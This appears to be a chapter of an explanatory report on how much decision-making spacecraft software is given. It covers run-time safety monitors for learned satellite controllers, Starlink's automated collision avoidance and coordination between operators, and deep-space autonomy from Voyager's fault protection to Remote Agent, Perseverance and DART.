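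There is also no complete proof that a learned controller is safe. Engineers can analyse classical control methods mathematically, but Chapin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet verify reinforcement learning to the same standard. Engineers can't test every case either, even for a small network. InnoCube's network takes 39 numbers as input, and trying just ten values of each would give 10³⁹ combinations. Researchers can prove some properties of small networks, and Djebko and colleagues call for more of this work.

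A run-time monitor avoids much of the problem, because engineers need to prove only that the monitor and the backup keep the spacecraft within its envelope, whatever the network outputs. They still have to identify the dangers themselves, because a monitor that checks only speed and distance won't detect that a satellite has photographed the wrong city.

### What learned controllers have been allowed to do in orbit

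The most cautious design lets a network make suggestions to conventional software. Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025), in *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, tested this on an Astrobee on 13 February 2025. An *optimiser* is a program that improves a rough path step by step until it meets the stated limits. It normally starts from a straight line, but the team started it from the path suggested by a network they had trained on about 13,000 solved examples.

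The network was allowed only to suggest a starting path. The optimiser enforced the limits on speed, force and distance from obstacles, and could report failure if it found no acceptable path. A bad suggestion should therefore mostly cause delay. Good suggestions reduced the number of steps by 60 per cent in tasks that involved turning, and by 50 per cent around obstacles similar to those in the training data.

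InnoCube's network had more authority, since it commanded the reaction wheels directly. Djebko and colleagues first ran it on 30 October 2025 during a ground contact, with operators on the loop. It settled the satellite within one degree of the target in 114 seconds. Ground contacts lasted about 12 minutes at most. Once InnoCube could run stored lists of commands, the team ran the network unsupervised for up to 15 minutes per experiment.

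The InnoCube team had set the limits beforehand. The satellite could rotate at no more than 20 degrees per second about any axis, because faster spinning might strain its antennas, weaken communication and reduce solar power. The team also capped the wheels' speed and how quickly it could change. A separate program, the Safety Cage, compared the satellite's readings with these limits, which operators could adjust by command. If a reading exceeded a limit, the Safety Cage would switch the network off and leave InnoCube idle until an operator reset it.

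The network settled within one degree in each of seven repeated turns, while the satellite's standard controller did so in three. Engineers hadn't tuned the standard controller for such accuracy, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better. The experiments are good evidence for the network, but the Safety Cage never had to intervene, so they didn't test whether it would have caught a bad command in orbit.

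The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates neural network control of satellite bus in orbit* (2026) describes a flight with less visible protection. A neural network controlled a small satellite's orientation within a single orbit, without human intervention. The satellite also carried a watchdog and guardrails. The watchdog was designed to detect situations that engineers had not verified and hand control to a backup, and the guardrails to intervene near preset limits. Both ran in "shadow mode", which normally means calculating a response without being able to carry it out. The laboratory presents them as a way to ensure the mission's safety, but in shadow mode they could only gather evidence for later flights. The laboratory doesn't say what else could have stopped the network.

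In August 2026, the defence company Shield AI (2026) and the software firm Sedaro announced a test on a satellite owned by NOVI Space. Hivemind, an autonomous pilot that Shield AI had previously used on aircraft, planned imaging, pointing and battery use for six satellites, five of them virtual. Hivemind's commands had to be approved by SAFE, a Sedaro program, and the real satellite carried out 189 approved commands over 24 hours. In the trade press, donmcgee (2026) reports that no operator had to intervene in real time.

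SAFE is closer to a predictive monitor than the Safety Cage is. In a separate demonstration on a NOVI processor, Sedaro used it to run 150 simulations of the host satellite and evaluate the likely results of its next decisions. But Shield AI doesn't report how many commands SAFE rejected. If it rejected none, the 189 approvals could mean that the planner was good or that the checks were lenient. Shield AI also doesn't say whether the version of Hivemind in orbit had a learned component, so the test in orbit may not have involved machine learning.

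### The Glass Box proposal

Barma and colleagues want to put a general-purpose checker, called Glass Box, between a satellite's AI and everything the AI can control. They borrow the term "constitutional" for its rules from a method of training language models, but Glass Box works after training, checking each proposed action.

Glass Box applies six rules. At least half a watt of spare power must remain, the temperature must lie between −20 and 70 degrees Celsius, and the battery must hold more than 20 per cent of its charge. No manoeuvre may raise the probability of collision above 1 in 10,000. The other two rules limit the radiation level and the network's uncertainty about its answer. Depending on how serious a violation is, Glass Box either substitutes a safe default and flags the problem for the ground, or blocks the action and, if necessary, puts the satellite in safe mode. Further rules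 cover behaviour over time, such as requiring the satellite to report an anomaly within two orbits and to stay in safe mode until recovery is confirmed.

Glass Box had not flown when Barma and colleagues described it, as they acknowledge. Their results are architecture and analysis, and they leave hardware measurements to later papers. InnoCube had already checked a learned controller against preset limits in flight.

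Several of the rules check current readings when they should check predicted ones. In the paper's worked example, a satellite is three minutes from entering the Earth's shadow with its battery at 31 per cent, and the AI proposes to search images for wildfires. The proposal passes the battery rule because the charge is above the 20 per cent threshold. But if the battery has a capacity of 20 watt-hours and the search continues through a 35-minute eclipse, at the paper's figure of 4.22 watts the charge would fall to about 19 per cent, below the threshold.

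The power rule does block the request, since the satellite would use slightly more power than its panels produce. Glass Box then postpones the search by six minutes, to what Barma and colleagues call the "post-eclipse" period. But the satellite would then be three minutes into the shadow, with no solar power. The rule would presumably block the request again, so the battery might be safe, but the example doesn't work as described.

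Barma and colleagues also prove that checking time grows only in proportion to the number of rules, provided the values to be checked are already available. The proof doesn't cover the work of calculating the probability of collision, which for a manoeuvre means predicting the satellite's new path and comparing it with the paths of other objects.

### When contact returns

Commands that controllers queue while a spacecraft is out of contact may be outdated by the time the link returns, so Eurasia Review treats reconnection itself as a safety event.

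Suppose a ground station fails and Plover is out of contact for several hours. At 14:00, the engineer queues a twenty-second burn to avoid an approaching rocket stage. At 15:00, Plover makes the same burn under its own authorisation. The link returns at 17:00 and delivers her command. If Plover executes it, it burns twice for one conjunction, and the second burn may take it towards another object.

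The Bundle Protocol, an internet standard for networks with long delays and interruptions, lets a sender set an expiry time for a stored message, which removes very old commands. It wouldn't necessarily help here, since the engineer might reasonably have made her command valid until 18:00. As Eurasia Review points out, the spacecraft's own software has to check whether a command still suits the spacecraft's state.

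It is safer for Plover to hold consequential commands and send its record first. Plover and the ground then establish which commands it carried out or rejected, which permissions have expired, how it is now configured, and whether any waiting command conflicts with something it has already done. The engineer sees that Plover made a burn at 15:00 and deletes her own burn command. New commands take effect only after these checks.

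An exchange of messages with a spacecraft near Earth may take a few minutes of a contact window. At Mars, it could take three-quarters of an hour, so it helps to attach conditions to each command. An engineer could send "burn for twenty seconds, provided that you have made no burn since 14:00 and hold at least 16 kilograms of propellant". The spacecraft can then reject the command at once if its state no longer matches what the engineer assumed.

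Permissions that could expire while a spacecraft is out of contact need more care. If Plover has not regained contact by noon on 30 June, it loses its authority to avoid collisions, and nobody can renew it. The engineer could have the permission narrow instead, for example to one burn a week and only for conjunctions with a probability of collision above 1 in 1,000. Basic protective reactions, such as closing a stuck valve, should not expire.

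Eurasia Review recommends that engineers rehearse these cases before launch by sending a test spacecraft an outdated command, restoring only some of its sensors, or extending a blackout beyond its planned length while the instruments disagree.

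## How do satellites near Earth avoid collisions without approval for each manoeuvre?

Plover can act on a probability of collision only because other people have tracked the debris, predicted its path and sent it the results. Most of this information comes from the United States military. Its radars and telescopes follow objects larger than about 10 centimetres in low orbit, according to NASA's handbook on collision avoidance (NASA, 2026). Most of these sensors are also used for other work, so a satellite operator can't simply request another observation of a piece of debris.

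### From tracking to manoeuvre

Each operator sends the military an *ephemeris*, a table of where its satellite will be over the coming days, including any planned burns. For satellites in low orbit, NASA recommends predicting seven days ahead and updating the predictions at least once a day, or three times a day below 500 kilometres, where the thin atmosphere makes orbits harder to predict.

Every eight hours, a squadron of the US Space Force *screens* these tables. Its software moves an imaginary ellipsoid along each satellite's predicted path and notes every object that enters it. For each object, the squadron sends the satellite's operator a message with the positions of both objects at closest approach and the uncertainty in each.

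The squadron doesn't judge how dangerous the encounter is. The operator, or a specialist working for it, has to calculate the probability of collision. If the uncertainty is equal in all directions and much larger than the objects themselves, then roughly

probability ≈ (R² ÷ 2σ²) × e^(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

Here R is the combined radius of the two objects, d is the predicted miss distance, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the prediction, a measure of how far off it is likely to be.

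Suppose the combined radius is 5 metres, the predicted miss distance is 300 metres and σ is 200 metres. The collision probability is about 1 in 9,900, just above the threshold of 1 in 10,000 at which NASA and many other operators act. If new tracking data reduce σ to 100 metres and the miss distance stays the same, the probability falls to about 1 in 72,000.

Bad data can also produce a low probability. If σ is two kilometres, the result is about 1 in 320,000, because the debris could be anywhere in a large region and few of the possible positions lead to a collision. A low probability can therefore mean that the encounter is safe or that the debris's position is poorly known, so analysts have to check the data before they trust the number. NASA, for example, usually won't act on a prediction that extends further into the future than the length of the tracking period it is based on.

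If the collision probability is still above the threshold when the operator has to decide, the operator plans a burn. Deciding early can allow a smaller burn, but the risk behind most warnings falls as new tracking data arrive, so an operator that waits often finds that the satellite doesn't need to move. NASA offers no clear rule for when to decide and notes that the choice can depend on who is available to work the later shift.

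The burn should cut the probability of collision to about 1 in 310,000, roughly one-thirtieth of the threshold. NASA found that reductions beyond that bring diminishing returns. The burn also must not raise the probability of any other collision above 1 in 10,000. To check this, the operator submits a new ephemeris that includes the burn, and the squadron screens it again.

If the other object is a working satellite, the two operators also have to agree which satellite will move. They do this by phone or email, and NASA reports that a manoeuvre may therefore take several days to plan and carry out.

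In this traditional process, computers do the screening and much of the calculation. People decide whether the data are good enough and whether and when to move the satellite, and then they send the command. People are therefore in the loop, and they usually have enough time to make these decisions.

### Could software learn which warnings will fade?

A program that could predict early which warnings will turn out to be low-risk would save fuel and staff time. In 2019, ESA released several years of conjunction messages and invited teams to train machine-learning models on them. Each model had to predict the final risk of an encounter from messages sent at least two days before it.

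The simple baseline prediction was that the risk in the latest message wouldn't change. Only about a dozen of the nearly one hundred teams beat it, the best by a modest margin. Dangerous encounters were rare in the data, so the models had few examples of the cases that mattered most.

The results of one competition in 2019 don't show what later methods could do, but they are consistent with the view of Frakes and colleagues that large constellations rely on conventional algorithms because there is too little data to train on.

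### A manoeuvre every 76 seconds

SpaceX reports twice a year on its Starlink satellites to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite communications in the United States. In its filing of 1 July 2026, SpaceX (2026) counts 65,137 avoidance manoeuvres by first-generation satellites and 142,015 by second-generation satellites from December 2025 to May 2026. The total is 207,152 in 182 days, or one every 76 seconds on average. An individual satellite manoeuvres about every ten days in the first generation and every eight in the second.

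If a person spent two hours on each manoeuvre, as in the earlier staffing estimate, SpaceX would need about 400 analysts for this work alone. At ten minutes each, it would need 33, but an analyst could do little more in that time than confirm the software's answer. Starlink satellites fly in low Earth orbit, where signal delays are milliseconds, so UNOOSA's rule, read naturally, would require human approval for each of these manoeuvres.

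Starlink satellites manoeuvre so often partly because SpaceX uses a very strict threshold. They move when the probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, while SpaceX gives the industry standard as 1 in 10,000. In the example with a σ of 200 metres, SpaceX would move a satellite if the predicted miss distance were below about 750 metres, compared with about 300 metres for an operator using the industry standard.

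Operators of large constellations have good reason to set a strict threshold, because the risks they ignore add up. Suppose each satellite ignores ten encounters a year that are just below the threshold. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, a single satellite would have a collision once in a thousand years on average, but a constellation of ten thousand would have ten every year. With SpaceX's threshold, the constellation would have one in about 33 years.

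The number of manoeuvres therefore depends on SpaceX's caution as well as the danger in orbit. The company has lowered its threshold for manoeuvring over time, so a rise from one filing to the next doesn't necessarily mean that traffic has become more dangerous. It also uses unspecified criteria based on miss distance. SpaceX reports these figures itself, and says it can't compare its rate with the rest of the industry because few other operators have to publish theirs. It doesn't report how many conjunctions its satellites assessed without moving, or how often a person overruled the software.

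The filing identifies the objects that Starlink satellites avoided most often. The top ten are all satellites rather than debris, and together they account for 13,541 manoeuvres, about one in fifteen. Four belong to one company, Satellogic. Agreements with a few operators could therefore affect a noticeable share of the manoeuvres.

However many burns it causes, the threshold is a fixed rule that people chose, so each burn falls under an authorisation in advance.

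### What the satellite does and what the ground does

Engineers from NASA, SpaceX and other organisations described Starlink's procedure in 2023 (Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*). The procedure divided the work as follows.

| Step | Where it happens |
|---|---|
| Tracking debris and other satellites | On the ground, by the US military |
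| Screening predicted paths every eight hours | On the ground, by the US military |
| Updating the satellite's own position and looking 48 hours ahead, about every ten minutes | On board |
| Planning burns to keep the satellite in its assigned place | On board |
| Checking the planned path against uploaded warnings, and changing it if the risk is too high | On board |
| Turning the satellite's plan into a public ephemeris | On the ground, by SpaceX |
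| Firing the thruster | On board |

The satellite can check a new path without asking the ground because it already has data on the objects it might meet there. The military screens the satellite's current path using an imaginary ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid is very large, the resulting messages cover the objects that the satellite will pass closely and also those it might meet if it moved. SpaceX uploads all the messages, and the satellite tests different burns against them until it finds one that is safe enough.

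The onboard software also has limits on when it can change plans. The part that keeps the satellite in position can change burns only if they are more than 12 hours away. Only the part that avoids collisions can change the plan for the next 12 hours. For satellites climbing to their working orbit or descending from it, the limit is three hours. A working satellite typically fires its thruster within about five hours of settling on a plan. Sometimes a burn creates a new danger beyond the period that the software covers, and the satellite has to move again.

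Whether the computer is on the satellite or on the ground matters little for human oversight. Newman and Hejduk (2024), in *Automating Maneuvers*, point out that laser links can keep a whole constellation in almost continuous contact with the ground. They define autonomy by whether the software uses current information from outside its own constellation and whether a person reviews each action. By that definition, a computer in an office that sends burn commands without review is as autonomous as one in orbit.

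Controllers are on the loop for a burn if they learn of it several hours ahead and can cancel it. But Starlink's satellites make about 47 avoidance burns an hour, too many for anyone to give each one much attention. In practice, people can watch for unusual cases and patterns while the other burns go ahead unexamined.

### When both satellites move

Debris is relatively easy to avoid because it doesn't manoeuvre. Suppose Plover and another satellite are due to cross the same point at the same moment, and each one's software assumes the other will hold its course. Both raise their orbits by 300 metres and meet at the higher point, even though both programs worked correctly with the information they had.

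Hejduk and colleagues consider collision avoidance between two constellations unsolvable if both plan manoeuvres at short notice and can't quickly share those plans. Agreeing that only one constellation will move its satellites out of the way isn't enough, because a satellite in the other may be about to make a routine burn to stay in position.

They compare the danger to the 2009 collision of the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, which produced one of the largest clouds of debris to date. The comparison is loose because Cosmos 2251 had been dead for years and couldn't have manoeuvred. The case shows what a collision can do to an orbit, but not what happens when two operators both dodge.

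Keeping people in charge doesn't guarantee coordination either. On 2 September 2019, ESA moved its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus out of the path of a Starlink satellite. ESA and SpaceX had exchanged emails on 28 August, when the estimated probability of collision was about 1 in 50,000 and neither saw a need to move. The estimate later rose above 1 in 1,000. SpaceX said afterwards a fault in its paging system had kept the operator on duty from seeing the later messages.

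ESA's staff raised Aeolus's orbit half a revolution before the closest approach, without an agreement with SpaceX. Both teams had days of warning and a negligible signal delay, but communication between their offices failed. ESA's decision to move was sensible, but it was safe only because the Starlink satellite stayed on its predicted path. If SpaceX's operator had also moved its satellite without telling anyone, the two burns could have cancelled each other out.

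### Deciding in advance who moves

In 2021, NASA and SpaceX made an agreement that removes this uncertainty. As Hejduk and colleagues describe it, SpaceX makes all the manoeuvres needed to avoid collisions between the two fleets. NASA announces its own planned burns at least 24 hours ahead and keeps to the announced path, which gives the military time to check it for possible collisions.

Hejduk and colleagues, who include NASA and SpaceX staff, call the arrangement effective and workable. But SpaceX has to do all the avoiding, and NASA can't change its plans at short notice. The arrangement would also be hard to extend to many large constellations, because one operator in every pair would have to take on the avoidance work.

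SpaceX uses a different method, which it calls "time-domain deconfliction", for satellites that pass through Starlink's orbits on their way up or down. The passing satellite's operator is responsible for avoiding a collision at first, and SpaceX takes over closer to the encounter. The operators don't need to discuss each case. Suppose Plover's operator and SpaceX set the handover at twelve hours before the encounter. If Plover's thruster fails twenty hours before it, the Starlink satellite still has time to move.

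SpaceX coordinated with other operators hundreds of times in the six months covered by its filing. It says that, outside such arrangements, other satellites moved to avoid Starlink satellites fewer than 20 times. The low number shows how much of the avoidance work SpaceX's own software does, but it excludes manoeuvres that other operators made under time-domain agreements, which SpaceX finds hard to count.

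Without an agreement, an operator that can decide later than the other can have an unfair advantage. If one operator has to commit 24 hours before an encounter and another can wait until 12 hours before, the second can always leave the first to move. Hejduk and colleagues see no technical solution to this and expect licensing authorities to set rules on how operators share the burden.

### The Starling experiment

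NASA had to find a more general solution because its Starling satellites were due to launch on a shared rocket to an altitude of 550 kilometres, in the middle of the Starlink constellation. Starling is a group of four small satellites that plan their own manoeuvres. NASA negotiated a somewhat higher release, but the satellites still passed close to the top of the constellation. NASA and SpaceX used the opportunity to design an experiment called Starling 1.5.

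A central ground computer, or hub, held the intended path of every participating satellite and compared each new path with the others. It was meant to return results in under a minute. An operator could submit a path only to see the results, or ask the hub to adopt it if it caused no serious conjunction. The operator could also announce a path it intended to follow regardless, which is the only choice for a satellite that can't manoeuvre.

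The designers first wanted the hub to accept only safe paths, so that its records would never contain a dangerous conjunction. But the hub can't refuse new predictions for satellites that can't manoeuvre. The rule would also have penalised frequent updates, because if two paths drifted towards each other, the first operator to submit a new prediction would have had to move. Operators could have avoided moving by updating rarely.

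The designers also gave up on having the hub tell operators what to do. The hub would have needed private information about every satellite and a set of rules that all countries accepted. Newman and Hejduk thought such agreement highly unlikely, particularly with Russia and China involved.

They settled instead on a shared board, where each serious conjunction starts with the label "none", meaning that nobody has taken responsibility. An operator can then mark it "claimed", which is a promise to avoid the collision, or "refused". Refusing can be reasonable, for instance if the operator's satellite has no thrusters, has broken down or has too little time left to plan a burn.

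Unlike a standing rule, the board shows when nobody has claimed a conjunction. The label stays at "none", and the other operator can claim it. Under a rule that SpaceX always moves, that operator can't tell whether SpaceX is about to act or hasn't received the warning. During the Aeolus encounter, ESA would have seen from the board that it shouldn't count on SpaceX. The board also keeps a record that licensing authorities can check afterwards.

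For the trial, the team planned to lower the threshold so that harmless encounters would trigger manoeuvres. People would be on the loop for these test cases, watching the automated system and able to stop it with kill switches. They would handle any dangerous conjunction themselves, which would put them in the loop. The team had to move the planned start from January to May 2024 because one of the four Starling satellites needed frequent rebooting.

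In March 2025, NASA reported that Starling had accepted responsibility for a close approach with a Starlink satellite through the screening service, then planned and made the manoeuvre by itself. NASA's *What is Starling*, revised in March 2026, calls the same event a "conjunction simulation test". That wording fits the plan to use harmless encounters and suggests that the satellites were never in much danger.

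The experiment is evidence that two operators' automated systems can agree on which satellite should move and act on the agreement. It provides little evidence of how reliably they would do so, because NASA describes only one manoeuvre. NASA also doesn't report how quickly the hub returned its results, how many conjunctions the satellites missed or whether anyone used a kill switch.

SpaceX now offers the screening service free to any satellite operator. Results typically arrive in less than a minute, according to Starlink's *Space Safety Platform Documentation*. People are still involved, since other operators can reach Starlink's collision-avoidance staff at any hour.

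### Satellites that don't share their plans

The service can compare only the plans that operators submit, and SpaceX complains about many of these in its filing. It says that some operators of manoeuvring satellites send no predictions for long periods, and that others send physically impossible paths or claim to know their satellite's position more precisely than they do. Overstated precision is hard to notice. In the earlier example with a miss distance of 300 metres, reporting a σ of 100 metres when the true figure is 200 makes a collision look seven times less likely than it is.

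SpaceX has built a tracking system called Stargaze to depend less on such data. Satellites carry small cameras called star trackers to work out which way they are pointing. Stargaze uses about 30,000 of these on Starlink satellites to record other objects as they pass. donmcgee reports that Stargaze registers about 30 million passes a day and can detect manoeuvres that other operators haven't announced.

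SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes one such case from late 2025. A Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from another company's satellite. Five hours before the encounter, the other satellite made an unannounced manoeuvre that reduced the distance to about 60 metres. The Stargaze system detected the change, and within an hour the Starlink satellite had planned a burn to avoid the other satellite. SpaceX argues that the response might have failed with less frequent observations, slower screening or a requirement for human approval.

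The incident strongly supports fast observation and screening, because the military's warning would have come after the encounter if its next screening had been more than five hours away. It is weaker evidence against human approval. The satellite had its plan ready about four hours before the encounter, which was enough time for an engineer on duty to approve a single burn. ESA's staff managed with only eight hours' notice in the Swarm case. Requiring approval becomes a problem when the engineer has to deal with 47 burns an hour and can't tell which one is urgent. SpaceX is also the only source for the incident and has an interest in showing that its system works.

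### What NASA advises

NASA's handbook has separate advice for operators whose software plans its own burns, chiefly that they announce each burn early enough for the military to screen it. A new ephemeris may just miss one screening and have to wait for the next, so NASA advises allowing 16 hours.

Once an operator has announced a burn, the satellite should carry it out as planned unless safety requires a change. Other operators may already have based their plans on that burn, so the satellite should keep to it even if the software finds a more efficient one. If a burn fails, the operator should quickly submit a new prediction of the satellite's path.

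NASA also wants controllers to be able to pause or abort any burn the software has planned, and to suspend automatic avoidance temporarily so that another operator can manoeuvre. Plover's withdrawal command would meet the first requirement, as long as the satellite is in contact with controllers before the burn.

The 16-hour notice is hard to reconcile with Starlink's practice in 2023, when a satellite could finalise a burn five hours before making it. Giving that much notice would also have been impossible in the Stargaze case, where the danger arose five hours before the encounter. Screening in under a minute could remove most of this conflict, but only among operators who use the same service. NASA's handbook, revised in August 2026, still describes a rapid clearing house for manoeuvre plans as a future development, and its change log lists no revision to the advice on automated manoeuvring.

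Commercial operators are free to ignore the handbook, although a regulator could turn parts of it into licence conditions.

### What would happen if avoidance stopped

As satellites have to dodge each other more often, they depend more on the systems that let them do it. In December 2025, the astronomer Sarah Thiele and colleagues proposed a measure of this dependence called the CRASH Clock. It estimates the average time until a collision if satellites stopped avoiding each other, for example because a solar storm had disabled them or made their positions too uncertain.

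Thiele and colleagues first put the figure at 2.8 days for mid-2025, compared with 121 days at the start of 2018, before the large constellations were launched. They later raised the 2025 figure, but it was still a matter of days.

Estimates of this kind treat satellites like the molecules of a gas, moving at random through a given space. Roughly,

average time to a collision ≈ 2V ÷ (N² × A × v)

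where V is the volume of the space, N is the number of satellites, A is the area within which two of them would hit each other, and v is their typical relative speed. Take ten thousand satellites in a layer 20 kilometres thick at an altitude of 550 kilometres. If two of them collide whenever their centres come within 6 metres, at a relative speed of 10 kilometres per second, the average time is about two and a half days. With five thousand satellites it would be ten days. The square of N explains why the estimate has fallen so steeply since 2018.

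Assuming that satellites move randomly probably makes the estimated time to a collision too short. Operators space the satellites of a constellation so that they don't meet, and this spacing would last for a while without any burns. But the estimate is an average, so a collision could happen sooner. If the average is two and a half days, the chance of a collision within the first day is about one in three.

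This affects how controllers can use the ability to pause autonomous avoidance, which NASA recommends. Pausing it on one satellite for an afternoon adds very little risk. If controllers found a serious fault in the avoidance software of a whole constellation and switched it off everywhere, they would have perhaps a few days to repair it, and they couldn't approve a thousand burns a day themselves in the meantime.

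## Which decisions have deep-space missions left to the spacecraft?

Near Earth, operators handed avoidance burns to software mainly because there were too many for people to review. Deep-space missions usually involve far fewer manoeuvres, and controllers may have weeks to discuss each one. They let the spacecraft make the decisions that would arrive too late from Earth, and a growing number that could wait but would each delay the mission by a day.

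### Fault protection

The oldest and broadest of these delegations is to *fault protection*, the onboard software and circuits that detect and respond to failures. People set the goal, which is to preserve the spacecraft and its contact with Earth. To achieve it, the software may switch to spare equipment, abandon the day's observations, turn the spacecraft or enter safe mode. It has this authority over nearly every system on board, throughout a mission that may last decades.

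When a reading crosses its limit, the software typically counts several bad readings in a row before it responds, so that one corrupted measurement doesn't trigger anything. It tries the mildest remedy first, such as resetting a device. If that fails, it switches to the spare, and if that fails too, it puts the spacecraft in safe mode. Engineers write these rules before launch and can adjust them by command later.

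If a spacecraft receives no command for a set period, it treats its receiver as broken and switches to the other one. In April 1978, controllers neglected to send Voyager 2 any command for a week. The probe switched from its working receiver to the spare, which had a fault and could no longer follow changes in the signal's frequency. Twelve hours later it switched back, and within about half an hour the main receiver failed for good. Nobody could command Voyager 2 for another seven days, until the same rule switched it to the spare again. Engineers learned to tune their transmitter to the narrow band that the spare could still pick up, and the probe went on to Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune.

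The rule was triggered wrongly the first time, because the receiver was working and controllers had simply not sent any commands. But a week later it rescued the mission when nobody on Earth could. Controllers afterwards authorised a reduced observing programme in advance and stored it on board. Voyager 2 would have carried it out by itself if the second receiver had also failed and commands could no longer reach it.

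A different automatic response helped destroy Mars Global Surveyor, a NASA orbiter, in November 2006. Five months earlier, engineers had sent it an update that wrote data to the wrong place in its memory. When the orbiter next made a routine adjustment of its solar panels, it reported a series of alarms and then turned to an angle that left one battery in direct sunlight. The battery overheated, and both batteries ran down. The orbiter's antenna was also pointing the wrong way, so it couldn't report its condition to Earth. The safety response had been programmed years earlier, and NASA's review found that it didn't check whether the new orientation was thermally safe.

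Fault protection has to change with the phase of the mission, as the authorisation for a docking does. On 4 July 2015, ten days before the New Horizons probe reached Pluto, two demanding jobs running at once overloaded its main computer. The probe switched to its backup computer, entered safe mode and radioed Earth. Signals took four and a half hours each way, but people diagnosed the problem, approved the recovery and had the probe observing again in three days. A three-day wait during the flyby would have defeated the mission's main purpose, so engineers had programmed the software to correct any fault in that period as well as it could and rejoin the timetable.

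### The Remote Agent experiment

Fault protection lets a spacecraft choose how to survive a fault, but people still write its daily schedule. In May 1999, NASA let software write the schedule too, on Deep Space 1, a technology-testing probe about 100 million kilometres from Earth. Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had built the software, called the *Remote Agent*.

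Controllers sent the probe goals instead of the usual list of timed commands. The goals included running the ion engine for much of the period and photographing asteroids to work out the probe's position. One program, the planner, worked out an order of activities that satisfied the goals without breaking constraints on power, time or pointing. For example, the probe couldn't thrust in one direction while aiming its camera in another. A second program, the executive, turned the plan into commands. A third compared the probe's readings with a model of how its parts should behave and, when the two didn't match, inferred which part had failed.

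This is level E4, the highest on the European scale, but the Remote Agent had no learned components. Engineers wrote its models and search methods. They also kept the probe's ordinary fault protection in place and could switch the experiment off by command.

The Remote Agent took control on 17 May, and the next morning controllers noticed that it hadn't shut down the ion engine when its plan required. They stopped the experiment and found the cause within hours. Two parts of the executive ran side by side and sent each other signals. If a signal arrived just after one part had checked for it but before that part began to wait, the part missed it. The two parts then waited indefinitely for each other.

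The fault had never shown up in ground tests because it depended on a coincidence of timing. The team decided not to repair it, because a recurrence was unlikely and they thought a hurried change to the software was riskier. They wrote a six-hour test instead and ran it on 21 May. It included three simulated failures: an electronics unit that needed reactivating, a sensor that gave false readings, and a thruster that wouldn't open. The Remote Agent dealt with all three, and the team judged that the experiment had met all its objectives.

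Two years before the flight, a group at Ames led by Klaus Havelund had checked part of the executive with a *model checker*, a program that explores every possible order of events in a simplified copy of the software. They found five errors, including one of the same kind as the fault that later stopped the Remote Agent. The later fault was in a part of the executive they hadn't analysed. Exhaustive checking can evidently find faults that ordinary testing misses, but only in the parts of the software that someone checks.

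A few days of flight couldn't show how reliable such a planner would be over years. Better evidence came from Earth orbit, where a similar planner ran on NASA's EO-1 satellite for more than a decade. It checked the satellite's images for eruptions and floods and rescheduled later observations to follow them. Signal delay was negligible, but an eruption might end before people on the ground looked at the first image and wrote a new schedule.

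### Landing on Mars and hitting an asteroid

The software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars on 18 February 2021 had less freedom than the Remote Agent, but a mistake would have ended the mission. People had chosen the landing site, Jezero crater, an ancient lake bed with cliffs, boulders and sand, but signals took eleven minutes to reach Earth, so the software had to fly the whole descent alone.

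Earlier landers could not determine where they were as they descended, so mission planners had to find a safe area large enough to cover every likely landing point. Perseverance used *terrain-relative navigation*. As it descended by parachute, a camera photographed the ground, and a computer matched features in the pictures to a map made from orbit to work out its position. The software then picked the safest spot it could still reach, up to about 600 metres away, and steered there with rocket engines.

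"Safest" was defined by hazard ratings that people had given each patch of ground before launch, after studying orbital images for slopes, rocks and sand. The onboard software couldn't revise these ratings or detect a boulder missing from the map. It could only combine the ratings with the spacecraft's position, which nobody could have known beforehand.

Perseverance landed within a few metres of the spot the software selected. Before the flight, NASA estimated that the new system raised the chance of a safe landing at Jezero from about 80 or 85 per cent to 99 per cent. One successful landing can't confirm the 99 per cent estimate. But without the system, NASA would probably have had to accept a much larger risk or send the rover to a flatter, less interesting site.

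DART, a NASA mission to test whether a collision can deflect an asteroid, left the final steering to the spacecraft. People chose the target, Dimorphos, a body about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger asteroid, and brought the spacecraft close to it. On 26 September 2022, about four hours before the spacecraft hit Dimorphos at 6 kilometres per second, onboard software took over the steering.

At first, DART's camera showed the asteroids Didymos and Dimorphos as a single point of light. Dimorphos, the smaller one, became distinguishable only in about the last hour. The software then had to tell the two apart, switch its aim to Dimorphos and fire the thrusters to correct the spacecraft's course. DART stopped manoeuvring about two and a half minutes before impact. It hit roughly 25 metres from the centre of Dimorphos and shortened the time the asteroid takes to orbit Didymos by about 33 minutes.

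DART was only 11 million kilometres from Earth, so sending a picture and receiving a reply would have taken about 73 seconds in total. The spacecraft would have covered nearly 450 kilometres in that time, and somebody would also have had to measure the picture and calculate a burn. Controllers watched the approach and still had time to send a command in its early stages, but they could not correct the aim in the last few minutes. At that speed, even a delay of a few seconds would have caused much the same difficulty.

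### Driving, aiming and finding its place

Perseverance can stop almost anywhere on Mars and wait for instructions, so people make most of the important choices. The rover has three functions for making small choices between their messages.

| Function | What people decide | What the rover decides | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoNav | The destination and usually some points along the way | How to get around rocks and steep ground | Forbidden areas, maximum tilt, a time to stop |
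| AEGIS | What kind of rock the scientists want to measure | Which rock in view to aim at | Directions in which the instrument may point |
| Mars Global Localization | The map, and when to use the function | Its own position on the map | Repeated calculations must agree |

AutoNav takes pictures as the Perseverance rover moves, builds a height map of the ground ahead and compares possible paths across it. In the rover's first Martian year, about 23 months, AutoNav evaluated 88 per cent of the 17.7 kilometres the rover drove. By December 2025, Perseverance had covered about 40 kilometres, and JPL put the autonomous share at more than 90 per cent. The rover once drove almost 700 metres without anyone reviewing its progress.

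AEGIS handles a decision with much smaller stakes, since a poor choice wastes a measurement and some time. After a drive, scientists would normally wait for pictures of the new surroundings to reach Earth before choosing a rock to examine. AEGIS chooses one from the pictures on board the rover, so the instruments can start work sooner. On the older Curiosity rover, which began using it in 2016, the system picked the kind of rock that scientists wanted in 93 per cent of cases, compared with an estimated 24 per cent for blind aiming. Perseverance has had a version since 2022.

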